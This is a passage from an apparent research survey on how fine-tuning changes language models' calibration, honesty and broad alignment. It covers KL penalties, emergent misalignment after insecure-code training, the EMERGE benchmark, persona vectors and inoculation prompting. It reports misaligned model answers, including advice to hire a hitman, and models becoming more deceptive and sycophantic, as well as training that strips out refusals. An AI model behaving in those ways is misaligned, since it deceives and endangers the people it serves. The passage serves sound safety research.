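ECE also depends on the questions. Suppose a model is always 80% confident, but is right on 90% of history questions and 70% of law questions. Its ECE is zero on a test with equal numbers of each, but 0.1 on law questions alone. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore define calibration relative to a particular set of questions. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) reports that 12 models were, on average, significantly worse calibrated on language-specific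 questions than on general ones.

### Confidence in probabilities and in words

With a multiple-choice question, researchers can read confidence directly from the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. An open question is harder, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues sample 50 answers from the model, group them by meaning and use the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Another method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

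The confidence a model states can disagree with the probabilities it assigns to its answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They then measured how often a correct answer had higher confidence than an incorrect one. The model's stated confidence scored 0.50, no better than chance, while the average probability of its answer tokens scored 0.72. Both were far too high overall, with expected calibration errors (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.37 and 0.36. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that models also tend to state only a handful of distinct confidence values.

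Readers usually see only the words of a reply. A divergence penalty computed on ordinary questions constrains the model's answers to those questions, but it doesn't directly constrain the number the model would give if asked how sure it was.

### Calibration before and after training

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that calibration worsened after the model was trained on human preferences, as Xiao and colleagues recount. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, compared seven newer models before and after their developers' alignment training and found much higher calibration error afterwards in every one. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Gemma-3-27B's accuracy fell from 49.4% to 47.8%, while its ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.48. On a set of difficult science questions, average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%. A developer who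 fine-tunes an aligned model may therefore be starting with one that is already badly overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation. Suppose a model is 70% confident on questions it gets right only 60% of the time. Lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce the loss used in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, so training tends to make that correction if it is easy to learn. Training on preferences or rewards may not. When the researchers compared three versions of one Mistral model, the version with preference training was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated.

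The table shows ECE before and after further training. Damani and colleagues trained an unaligned base model and asked it to state its confidence. Xiao and colleagues started from aligned models, trained them on multiple-choice questions and read confidence from the answer letters.

| Model | Training | ECE in the trained domain | ECE outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | Reinforcement learning on HotpotQA | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.40 → 0.46 |
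| Qwen2.5-7B base | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.45 → 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | Supervised, multiple choice | 0.20 → 0.02 | 0.12 → 0.07 |
| Vicuna-7B | Supervised, multiple choice | 0.14 → 0.04 | 0.09 → 0.03 |
| Olmo 2 7B | Supervised, multiple choice | 0.16 → 0.05 | 0.13 → 0.02 |
| Mistral-7B | Supervised, multiple choice | 0.20 → 0.07 | 0.13 → 0.04 |

On HotpotQA, ECE improved because the model's answers got better, which brought accuracy closer to its inflated confidence. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the final ECE of 0.37 is what a model with that accuracy would score if it claimed certainty about every answer. On six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed (53.3% to 53.9%) but calibration got worse, which a test on HotpotQA alone would have missed.

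The reward explains much of this. It gave the model a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, whatever confidence it expressed. Damani and colleagues then tried a reward that also depends on the stated confidence $q$:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer at 90% confidence now scores −0.81, and one at 20% scores −0.04. ECE on HotpotQA fell to 0.03, at almost the same accuracy. On the other six datasets it was 0.21, much better than the base model's 0.40 but still seven times the error in the trained domain.

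Supervised fine-tuning can leave a similar gap. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, trained an instruction-tuned Llama3-8B on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. After training, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 11.2% on OpenBookQA and between 17.6% and 23.4% on business, culture, history and psychology. These figures compare subjects after training, so they don't measure how much calibration the model lost. A method for reducing overconfidence lowered ECE to 2.5% on OpenBookQA, but ECE on the other four subjects was still 9.8% to 14.8%.

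Wang and colleagues trace much of the overconfidence to training examples the model could already answer. When they trained only on such examples, accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps but confidence kept rising. With unfamiliar examples, accuracy and confidence rose together. Dropping a quarter of the familiar examples improved calibration on one dataset but worsened it on another, so removing them was not a reliable fix.

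The best evidence that confidence can stay accurate outside the test set comes from Xiao and colleagues. All four of their models became better calibrated both in the trained domain and outside it after ordinary supervised training on 3,000 questions, with no explicit calibration term. However, the outside test was ARC-Challenge, another set of multiple-choice science questions, so it was similar to the training data. The models had also started out overconfident, which left plenty of room to improve.

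Fine-tuning has raised confidence in some other aligned models and lowered it in others. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence on competition problems from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its accuracy improved, but its calibration got worse. According to *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), fine-tuning on Arabic made some well-calibrated models less certain, with almost no gain in accuracy. Calibration can also worsen while confidence stays the same if a model starts making more errors, as Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models did.

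### Why a fall in honesty is a different result

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice and tested it on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. The share of honest answers fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The original model scored 53.6% in another test in the study, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

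MASK checks whether a model contradicts beliefs it has stated elsewhere. It is designed to keep this separate from whether the beliefs are true, and it doesn't compare confidence with accuracy. Suppose a model is 95% sure of its answers, is wrong on half of them, and repeats them under pressure. MASK would score it as honest, even though it is very badly calibrated. Another model might be well calibrated in a neutral setting but lie when instructed to sell a product.

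The MASK result shows that training on bad financial advice can make a model less honest, but it gives no information about the model's calibration, so a developer who cares about both needs a separate test for each.

### What a divergence penalty preserves

*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) lists overconfident outputs among the problems that a KL penalty can mitigate. This is plausible for questions where training shouldn't change the model's answers. If the reference model is well calibrated on those questions, a fine-tuned model with zero divergence from it is equally well calibrated, and Pinsker's inequality limits how far the probabilities can move when the divergence is small.

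Calibration compares confidence with accuracy, and fine-tuning is meant to change accuracy on the new task. A model that gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.6 on every two-option question and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated. If fine-tuning raises its accuracy to 90% and it still gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.6, it is underconfident by 30 percentage points.

The penalty favours this underconfident result. To go from 60 correct answers in 100 to 90, the model can swap the two probabilities on 30 questions and leave the other 70 alone. Each swap has a divergence of

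$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 0.08 \text{ nats},$$

which averages out at about 0.024 nats over all 100 questions. If the model also raises its confidence to 0.9 on every question, as good calibration requires, the average is about 0.32 nats. The accurate, well-calibrated model therefore incurs about thirteen times the penalty of the accurate, underconfident one. Training on correct answers pushes confidence up, so the outcome depends on the strength of the penalty.

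A penalty could keep the model's stated confidence at "60%" while its answers improve.

*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) gives an example of the pull towards old probabilities, from training a small model with reinforcement learning on a task with eight-digit numbers. Under a standard KL penalty, the model's probability of getting certain crucial digits right often fell back to its initial level. With a modified penalty, the probability rose and stayed high. The experiment measured performance rather than calibration, and a model held back in this way may make more mistakes without becoming worse calibrated.

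A KL penalty also preserves any overconfidence in the reference model. On the questions that Xiao and colleagues used, it would have limited the changes that made their four aligned models better calibrated. Hu and colleagues found that moving towards a model that is already well calibrated helps. They mixed the parameters of aligned models with those of their base models. On the difficult science questions, one mixture cut the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.320 to 0.065 and raised accuracy from 29.1% to 33.0%. But moving towards the base model also increased toxicity, and mixing parameters differs from penalising KL divergence.

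Few studies test the penalty directly. The closest is *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026), which measured calibration after training with a KL penalty. The training rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for using confident language. On 1,000 MMLU questions, ECE went from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be chance ($p = 0.38$). The penalty may have protected calibration, but the training may also have been too short to damage it. The model may also have resisted the training, since it had corrected the planted error in two of three prompts sampled beforehand. Sahoo did not train a version without the penalty, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

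Reports of damage are equally hard to interpret. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a collapse in calibration under GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. GRPO's standard formula includes a KL penalty, but researchers often switch it off, as Damani and colleagues did, so the use of GRPO doesn't establish that the penalty was active when calibration collapsed.

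*Where to Look* (2026) compares two strengths of penalty for a model that moves through a scene to reach a particular viewpoint. The model's rate of stopping errors was 2.4% before reinforcement learning, and rose to 10.9% with the stronger penalty and 23.5% with the weaker one. The study calls this "stop calibration", but the term refers to when the model decides to stop. The study did not compare the model's confidence with its accuracy.

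Nobody appears to have published a proper test of this. Such a test would fine-tune one aligned model at several penalty strengths, including zero, and compare the versions at equal task accuracy. It would need to measure token probabilities and stated confidence, on both the new task and unrelated subjects.

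## Whether a list could have anticipated broad misalignment from narrow training

Researchers knew about sycophancy and overconfidence well before they measured them after fine-tuning, so a developer could have listed both. In February 2025 a research team reported a side effect that hardly anyone had thought to look for. After being trained to write insecure code, GPT-4o gave violent and anti-human answers to questions unrelated to programming. Later studies confirmed that many other kinds of narrow training can also produce this emergent misalignment.

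Developers can now test for the harms these studies found. It is less clear that anyone could have picked the right tests in advance, or that the current tests would catch the next unexpected harm.

### The insecure-code experiment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature*. They used 6,000 synthetic coding tasks as training data. In each one, a user asked for help with a program, and the answer was only code with a security flaw. Neither side mentioned security. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code does so but also gives everyone with access to the computer permission to change the copy.

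After training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new coding tasks, as intended. The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They sampled many answers to each question and had another copy of GPT-4o score them from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 for alignment.

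The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The fine-tuned model suggested that a bored user look for expired pills in the medicine cabinet, and it suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer model, and close to zero for weaker models.

In one control, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for code with vulnerabilities, for example to teach a class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent implied by an answer matters more than its content. If so, the problem would be hard to spot in advance, because the harmful and teaching datasets contain the same code.

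The effect also appeared with data that look even less dangerous. The researchers told a model to be evil and had it continue number sequences, then removed the instruction and trained GPT-4o on the sequences alone. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The trained model gave the most misaligned answers when a question had the same format as the training data. Some insecure-code models that had seemed unaffected also showed misalignment when asked to answer in the form of Python code, an early hint of conditional misalignment.

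According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident. Experts surveyed before publication had not expected it, and the team calls its first findings "surprising even to researchers in the field". The theorem of Awasthi and colleagues might have led someone to expect some spillover, but it gives no reason to expect the praise for the Nazis that appeared among the models' answers.

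### How it differs from losing refusal

Betley and colleagues tested whether training on insecure code had simply undone the model's safety training by comparing their models with others they had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The comparison models complied but did not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models typically kept refusing openly harmful requests while giving harmful answers to innocent questions.

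A constraint on refusal would therefore have had little to correct, as in the warmth training of Ibrahim and colleagues. But the insecure-code models did differ markedly from the controls on two other existing tests, TruthfulQA and Machiavelli, a 2023 benchmark that measures how often a model behaves unethically in text-based games. Running either test after the fine-tuning would have warned even a developer who knew nothing about emergent misalignment, though few people would have thought to test a coding assistant's ethics in a game.

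Removing refusal can also cause damage beyond its target, but of a different kind. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, tried to stop two small models from refusing requests in a single category. They collected the model's own refusals and trained it to make them less likely, without showing it any harmful answers. For a refusal $y$ to a prompt $x$, let

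$$r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)}$$

be the change in its log-probability relative to the reference model. The training loss is the average of

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta r}\big),$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. The slope of this loss with respect to $r$ is 1 at the start, when $r = 0$, and approaches zero as the refusal becomes very unlikely. Training therefore pushes hard at first and eases off once the model has unlearned the refusal, which is meant to limit damage to its other abilities.

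The table gives refusal rates, in percent, when they targeted the category they called safety, a mixed set of dangerous requests from four public benchmarks.

| Model | Safety (target) | Cybersecurity | Bias | Toxicity | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 94.0 | 67.0 | 96.5 | 100 | 28.0 |
| After unlearning | 36.6 | 10.0 | 39.5 | 96.5 | 9.5 |
| Unlearning plus refusals from other categories | 40.9 | 69.5 | 56.5 | 94.0 | 18.0 |
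| Qwen-7B, original | 98.0 | 93.0 | 100 | 100 | 32.0 |
| After unlearning | 18.3 | 13.0 | 62.0 | 71.0 | 25.0 |
| Unlearning plus refusals from other categories | 16.1 | 55.0 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 25.0 |

In both models, refusal of cybersecurity requests fell proportionally at least as much as refusal in the target category. Accuracy on MMLU hardly changed, so a test of general knowledge would not have detected this. Targeting cybersecurity did less harm to refusal in other categories. It cut Mistral's refusal of safety requests from 94% to 64%, but refusal on bias fell only two percentage points.

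Mushtaq and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, but they measured only whether the models refused. Their result shows that refusal in one category depends on refusal in others. They didn't test whether unlearning refusal in one category also produces the hostile answers Betley and colleagues saw, such as those to a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world.

The result is partly encouraging for anyone writing a list. Adding examples of refusal from the other categories restored much of the refusal the models had lost, and fully restored Mistral's refusal of cybersecurity requests. The damage was also somewhat predictable from the model's hidden states, which the researchers compared across categories before any unlearning. In Mistral, the direction for cybersecurity overlapped most with safety requests, and the direction for safety overlapped with all the other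 categories. This roughly matched where refusal later fell. But the researchers could make this comparison and add those examples only for categories they had already named.

### Eight behaviours instead of one score

Most studies of emergent misalignment have followed the original method of asking a few open questions and reporting a single overall rate. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces EMERGE, a benchmark that separately scores a longer list of eight behaviours: abusive content, anti-human sentiment, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. It has 3,202 test items, about 400 per behaviour.

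They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of thirteen datasets, producing 104 models. The datasets include insecure code, false mathematics and bad advice on law, finance and careers. To avoid counting what a model had been trained to do, they removed test items on the same subject as its training data. They also trained a control for each model, using the same prompts with good answers for all but one of the datasets.

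Behaviours that start at different rates are hard to compare, so EMERGE divides each rise by the largest rise that was possible. If a behaviour occurs at rate $r_b(M)$ in the original model and $r_b(M')$ in the fine-tuned one, its shift is

$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b(M') - r_b(M)}{1 - r_b(M)}.$$

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model now shows the behaviour every time.

The average shift across behaviours was 0.233 for models trained on the flawed data and −0.023 for the controls. The table gives averages over the thirteen datasets for each model.

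| Model | Mean shift, all behaviours | Deception before (%) | Change in deception (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 57.8 | +27.3 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 46.0 | +23.7 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 56.4 | +17.8 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 40.1 | +35.3 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 40.7 | +34.5 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 57.2 | +14.1 | −1.6 |
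| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 70.3 | +12.3 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 62.3 | +0.2 | 0.0 |

All three Gemma models refused slightly more often after fine-tuning and also became more deceptive. The clearest case is Gemma-4-31B, whose deception score rose by 0.425 while no other score rose by more than 0.07. A developer checking that model for refusal, toxicity or sycophancy would have found almost nothing wrong.

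The 0.425 is the increase in deception as a share of the maximum possible increase. Gemma-4-31B already gave deceptive answers 70.3% of the time, because the test prompts pressure models to lie, and the rate rose by 12.3 points. That increase is substantial, but the model did not go from being honest to lying nearly half the time.

The usual eight questions can miss such changes completely. After fine-tuning on the insecure-code dataset, the eight models scored an average of 0.00 on them, even though discrimination had risen by 0.18. Fine-tuning on flawed mathematics also gave an average of 0.00, although deception had risen by 0.31. So a developer who fine-tuned one of these models on insecure code, the data that started this research, and then asked the original questions in their plain form would probably have concluded that the model had not changed.

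Domingues and colleagues also compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models, about a quarter of all possible pairs, that had identical rates on the usual questions. For each pair, they found the behaviour on which the two models differed most. The median of these largest gaps was 0.28, compared with 0.07 when they scored a single model on different random samples of the test items. Deception was the behaviour with the largest gap in 63% of the pairs where that gap exceeded 0.20.

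### How far to trust the scores

One weakness of the benchmark is that Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so their error bars show uncertainty about the test items but not variation between training runs. This matters more for individual results, such as one model's score on one dataset, than for a rise in deception that appeared in seven of the eight models.

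The share of coherent answers also fell, by 26.5 points for Qwen3-8B and 23 for Ministral-3-14B. EMERGE leaves out incoherent answers, so these models' scores are based on a smaller and possibly unusual set of answers. Ministral-3-14B, which had the largest mean shift, also lost 6.7 points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. Neither problem affects Gemma-4-31B, whose coherence and ability barely changed.

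Two language models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4.1-mini, judged every answer. They usually agreed with each other, but on deception they agreed poorly with a human annotator. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.44 for Llama and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. These estimates are rough because they come from one annotator and only about 22 answers per behaviour, but deception, which had the most striking results, was also among the behaviours the judges identified least reliably.

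A judge that confuses errors with lies could make a model look more deceptive when it had only become less accurate. This probably doesn't explain the result for Gemma-4-31B, because its hallucination score rose by just 0.001. Training on good answers reduced deception by 0.114 on average, so the rise in deception wasn't a general effect of fine-tuning. Some of the rise could still come from a greater willingness to play along with prompts that ask for a lie, which is a milder problem than a new tendency to deceive.

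Qwen3.8-27B's average misalignment rate barely changed after training, going from 13.5% to 13.7%, and no behaviour changed notably on any dataset. The adapters had learned the data and were active during the test. Domingues and colleagues suspect that the model's design explains the result. Only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention to pass information between tokens. The other 48 use a different mechanism, which the adapters did not modify. If this is the reason, a developer who trained all the parameters might see the usual rise in misalignment, and the model would then be no safer than the others.

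Other researchers doubt some of the wider evidence for emergent misalignment. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested a small Qwen model fine-tuned on ordinary datasets. After training on fiction, the model sometimes answered serious questions in the style of a story, and the usual judge marked this as misaligned. When the researchers described the training data to the judge and told it to ignore such habits, only traces of misalignment remained. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but mostly because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the lengths were equalised, the models could become misaligned repeatedly.

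These criticisms are most damaging to studies that report rates of a few percent in small models. They don't explain the gap between 20% and 0% in GPT-4o, or why the same insecure code had no such effect when the user asked for it. EMERGE's controls make it unlikely that format or subject alone caused the shifts, though insecure code is the one dataset without a closely matched control.

### The case that a longer list is enough

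Someone who favours lists can point out that EMERGE contains very little new material. Its items on anti-human sentiment come from a 2022 collection of statements about seeking power and escaping human oversight. Its questions on discrimination and common misconceptions also date from 2022. A developer in January 2025 could have assembled tests for seven of the eight behaviours from published benchmarks. On this view, researchers had already identified most of the relevant harms, and the only surprise was that training on code could cause them.

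The list also doesn't have to be complete to give a warning, because the behaviours tend to get worse together. Domingues and colleagues measured how many independent dimensions the shifts had. They first removed differences between datasets, then calculated the correlations between the eight behaviours across the 104 fine-tuned models. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_8$ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which give the amount of variation along each independent direction, the effective number of dimensions is

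$$\frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

This would be 8 if the behaviours varied independently and 1 if they always moved together. The result was 1.63, and a single direction accounted for 77.5% of the variation. A developer who tested only for toxicity and discrimination would therefore have a good chance of noticing a model that had also become hostile to humans. (Whether *constraining* those two behaviours during training would prevent the hostility is a separate question.)

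A ninth behaviour would also be easy to add, because EMERGE accepts any dataset in its format without changes to the code.

### The case that the list came too late

The missing eighth behaviour is deception. EMERGE takes its deception questions from MASK, which appeared in March 2025, a month after the first report of emergent misalignment. Deception showed the largest shift in nine of the thirteen datasets and was one of the two behaviours that tracked the overall average least closely. Leaving it off the list would have been the most serious omission, because the other behaviours gave little indication of it. For Gemma-4-31B, the mean shift of the other seven behaviours is only 0.024.

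That developer could have written a test for lying without waiting for MASK, since deception was already a known concern. More generally, though, the next behaviour to change on its own may be one that nobody is concerned about yet. Domingues and colleagues write that their eight behaviours are "not intended to cover every form of misalignment". They chose them after other researchers had been publishing examples of what could go wrong for more than a year.

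## Whether protecting a few behaviours protects the rest

The eight behaviours in EMERGE mostly got worse together. If they share an internal cause, a developer could keep that cause from changing during fine-tuning and would need only a very short list of protected behaviours. Research on personas inside language models gives this idea some support. In other experiments, however, protection often did not extend to subjects or phrasings missing from the protective examples.

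### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's hidden states that corresponds to a trait, such as malice or sycophancy. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes how to find one. Researchers write one prompt that brings out the trait and another that suppresses it, and the model answers the same questions under both. A second model discards answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended trait. The researchers then subtract one set's average hidden state from the other's, as Du and colleagues did to find the refusal direction. Adding a multiple of the vector to the hidden states while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

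Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for these vectors in versions of OLMo-3-7B saved during its training. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and they still steered the finished assistant. A developer could therefore find such vectors before fine-tuning begins. But the vector for evil reached its full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour barely worked by the end of pretraining. If many behaviours share a cause, that cause probably doesn't control the whole character.

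### Removing a persona subspace during training

The strongest evidence for a shared cause comes from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any further fine-tuning, read each answer in a set twice, once with a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the answer's tokens were identical both times, the difference in hidden states reflected the prompt's description of the speaker.

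Nadaf collected these differences in four subjects, including code and sports, and kept the four main directions in each. On a scale where identical sets score 1, the sets from different subjects overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with about 0.0008 expected for random sets. The shared part lay mostly outside the directions for writing style.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on narrow bad advice while removing this subspace from the hidden states at every step. If the columns of $P$ are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace, the operation is

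$$h \leftarrow h - PP^\top h.$$

After ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice, the model gave misaligned answers to 27.7% of unrelated questions. Removing the persona subspace throughout training reduced the rate to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size resulted in a rate of 27.5%. Nadaf also added the persona subspace to the original model, which had not been trained on the bad advice, and misalignment rose to as much as 45.4%.

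Applying the same projection to the weight gradients barely changed the misalignment rate, which was 26.6% with the projection and 26.7% without it. Knowing which direction to protect is evidently not enough if the protection is applied in the wrong place. Nadaf's explanation is that the model reads the persona from one set of directions, but the parameter updates that create the bad persona lie in others. Removing the subspace from the hidden states works however the signal got there, while the gradient projection blocks only one route. The comparison isn't exact, since the gradient experiment trained fewer of the model's weight matrices.

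The successful projection also stopped the model from doing the narrow task. Its score for giving bad advice within its subject fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Few developers would want to keep that behaviour, but Nadaf couldn't tell whether the projection had removed misalignment or the ability to represent a bad character. A model without that ability might be safe but unable to help a novelist write criminals. The experiment covered only one model and did not test its general ability under the projection.

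A rate of 0.0% also doesn't show that everything else stayed the same, because the outcome was a single judgement of how aligned each answer was. That judgement could easily miss a change like the one in EMERGE, where Gemma-4-31B became markedly more deceptive while its other scores hardly moved.

### Whether the trait needs a name

To build the subspace, Nadaf had to describe a speaker as reckless or cautious. This is much simpler than listing every harmful answer, but it still requires choosing a trait. The experiment gives no evidence that the same contrast would limit flattery.

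Inoculation prompting shows more clearly how much behaviour is covered by naming a trait. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) train the model with a system prompt that explicitly asks for the unwanted trait, then leave the prompt out when they use the model. Because the prompt already makes the trait likely, training does less to make it part of the model's general behaviour.

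In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. When they added the prompt "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the finished model answered in English but still often used capitals. With a prompt about capitals instead, it learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals. This selectivity makes the method useful, but it also means that naming one trait gave little protection against the other, even though every training example contained both.

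The broader prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also worked, greatly reducing emergent misalignment from datasets of insecure code, answers that game their scoring, and odd tastes in art and music. A prompt that closely resembled a successful one but didn't mention the bad behaviour didn't help. When the misalignment appeared only with a trigger word, the "evil" prompt was much less effective than one that also mentioned an unusual token. Developers can apparently use a general description, as long as it is true of what the model learns from the data.

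*Objective Matters* (2026) reports a case where protection on one measure didn't carry over to another. Inoculation prompting made a Llama model trained on school mathematics clearly more resistant to attacks, but the model's scores on narcissism, psychopathy and similar traits shifted about as much as after ordinary fine-tuning. Most of these shifts were small enough to be noise.

### Suppressing one trait and measuring refusal

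Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the question directly in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on data that teach either sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts). They added the trait's persona vector to the hidden states during training and removed it afterwards, much as Wang, Zou and Wu did with their sycophancy direction. They then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. In the table, each arrow runs from fine-tuning without steering to fine-tuning with the strongest steering, and lower is safer.

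| Model | Steering for hallucination, HarmBench (%) | Steering for sycophancy, HarmBench (%) | Steering for sycophancy, XSTest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0 → 22.0 | 8.2 → 11.9 | 8.5 → 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3 → 4.4 | 20 → 14 | slight rise |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2 → 6.3 | 48 → 48 | 42 → 59 |

Steering for hallucination did more for refusal than for hallucination, which remained at 70% or higher in every model. So protecting one behaviour can protect another, but this effect would have been hard to predict from the trait's name. The hallucination data had also badly damaged refusal, and Tang and colleagues suggest that much of the gain in refusal may come from undoing that damage.

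A developer would be more likely to put sycophancy on a list of behaviours to protect, and in that case the effect on refusal was small and inconsistent. On Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with the unsafe requests in XSTest rose by 17 points, while HarmBench results did not change. General knowledge scores barely moved on the Qwen models and varied by less than five points on Llama, so a developer could not have detected the change in refusal from them. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences are unreliable. Still, the pattern fits what Wang, Zou and Wu found for sycophancy and refusal.

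Traits also differ in how they spread between subjects. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject and tested them on others. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate of the behaviour on the training subject and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate elsewhere, the results lay close to a line,

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

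where $\Phi^{-1}$ is a standard transformation that stretches percentages near 0 and 100. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so the behaviour spread less only because the model had learned less of it. Training only the last three layers gave a lower slope for unsafe advice than training the first three, in all ten pairs of subjects. It made almost no difference to sycophancy, which was about as common on new subjects as on the training subject. A developer who adopted this measure after testing it on unsafe advice would have no protection against the spread of flattery.

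### A few hundred good examples

A developer can use proxy alignment data, a small set of examples of good behaviour meant to represent alignment in general. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested how well such a set protects alignment beyond its own examples. They kept the set to less than a quarter of the size of the training data and chose examples that didn't cover every situation where the model might behave badly.

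In the medical experiment, Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. The aim was a model that gave bad advice on medical questions but behaved well everywhere else. The bad advice stood in for any behaviour that is useful in one setting and dangerous in others. The proxy data were about 300 helpful, harmless and honest answers. A judge scored the finished model's answers from 0 to 100, and any answer below 80 counted as misaligned because the original model never scored lower.

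In the other experiment, the researchers trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed an answer, always a correct one, and asked whether it was right. The data therefore contained no sycophancy, but the replies agreed with every answer a user proposed.

The model got better at these problems and at remainders, which weren't in the data. It also began to confirm wrong answers, most often in mathematics but also about capital cities and medicine. The researchers counted only questions that the model answered correctly when asked plainly, so the errors didn't come from a lack of knowledge. A developer who read the data line by line would have found nothing false in it. The researchers' proxy data consisted of replies that corrected users who were wrong about capital cities.

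They compared seven methods, counting the two kinds of mixing as one.

| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing | Adds the proxy examples to the training data | No gain in alignment after medical training |
| Mixing with extra weight | Counts errors on the proxy examples more heavily | Better alignment, but the model learned less of the task |
| KL penalty | Penalises divergence from the reference model on the proxy data | Among the two best in the medical experiment, promising against sycophancy |
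| Preference training | Trains on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers | Among the two best in the medical experiment |
| Representation constraint | Keeps hidden states on the proxy data near their original values | Promising against sycophancy |
| Gradient projection | Makes each task update perpendicular to the gradient on the proxy data | Best trade-off against sycophancy |
| Safe LoRA | Projects the finished adapter onto a direction associated with alignment | Weak in both experiments |
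| O-LoRA | Learns the task and the proxy data in perpendicular subspaces | Ineffective |

No method avoided the trade-off between learning the task and staying aligned. The medical results varied little between training runs, but the sycophancy results varied a lot over six runs, so the ranking of the better methods on sycophancy is uncertain.

### Why the KL penalty beat mixing

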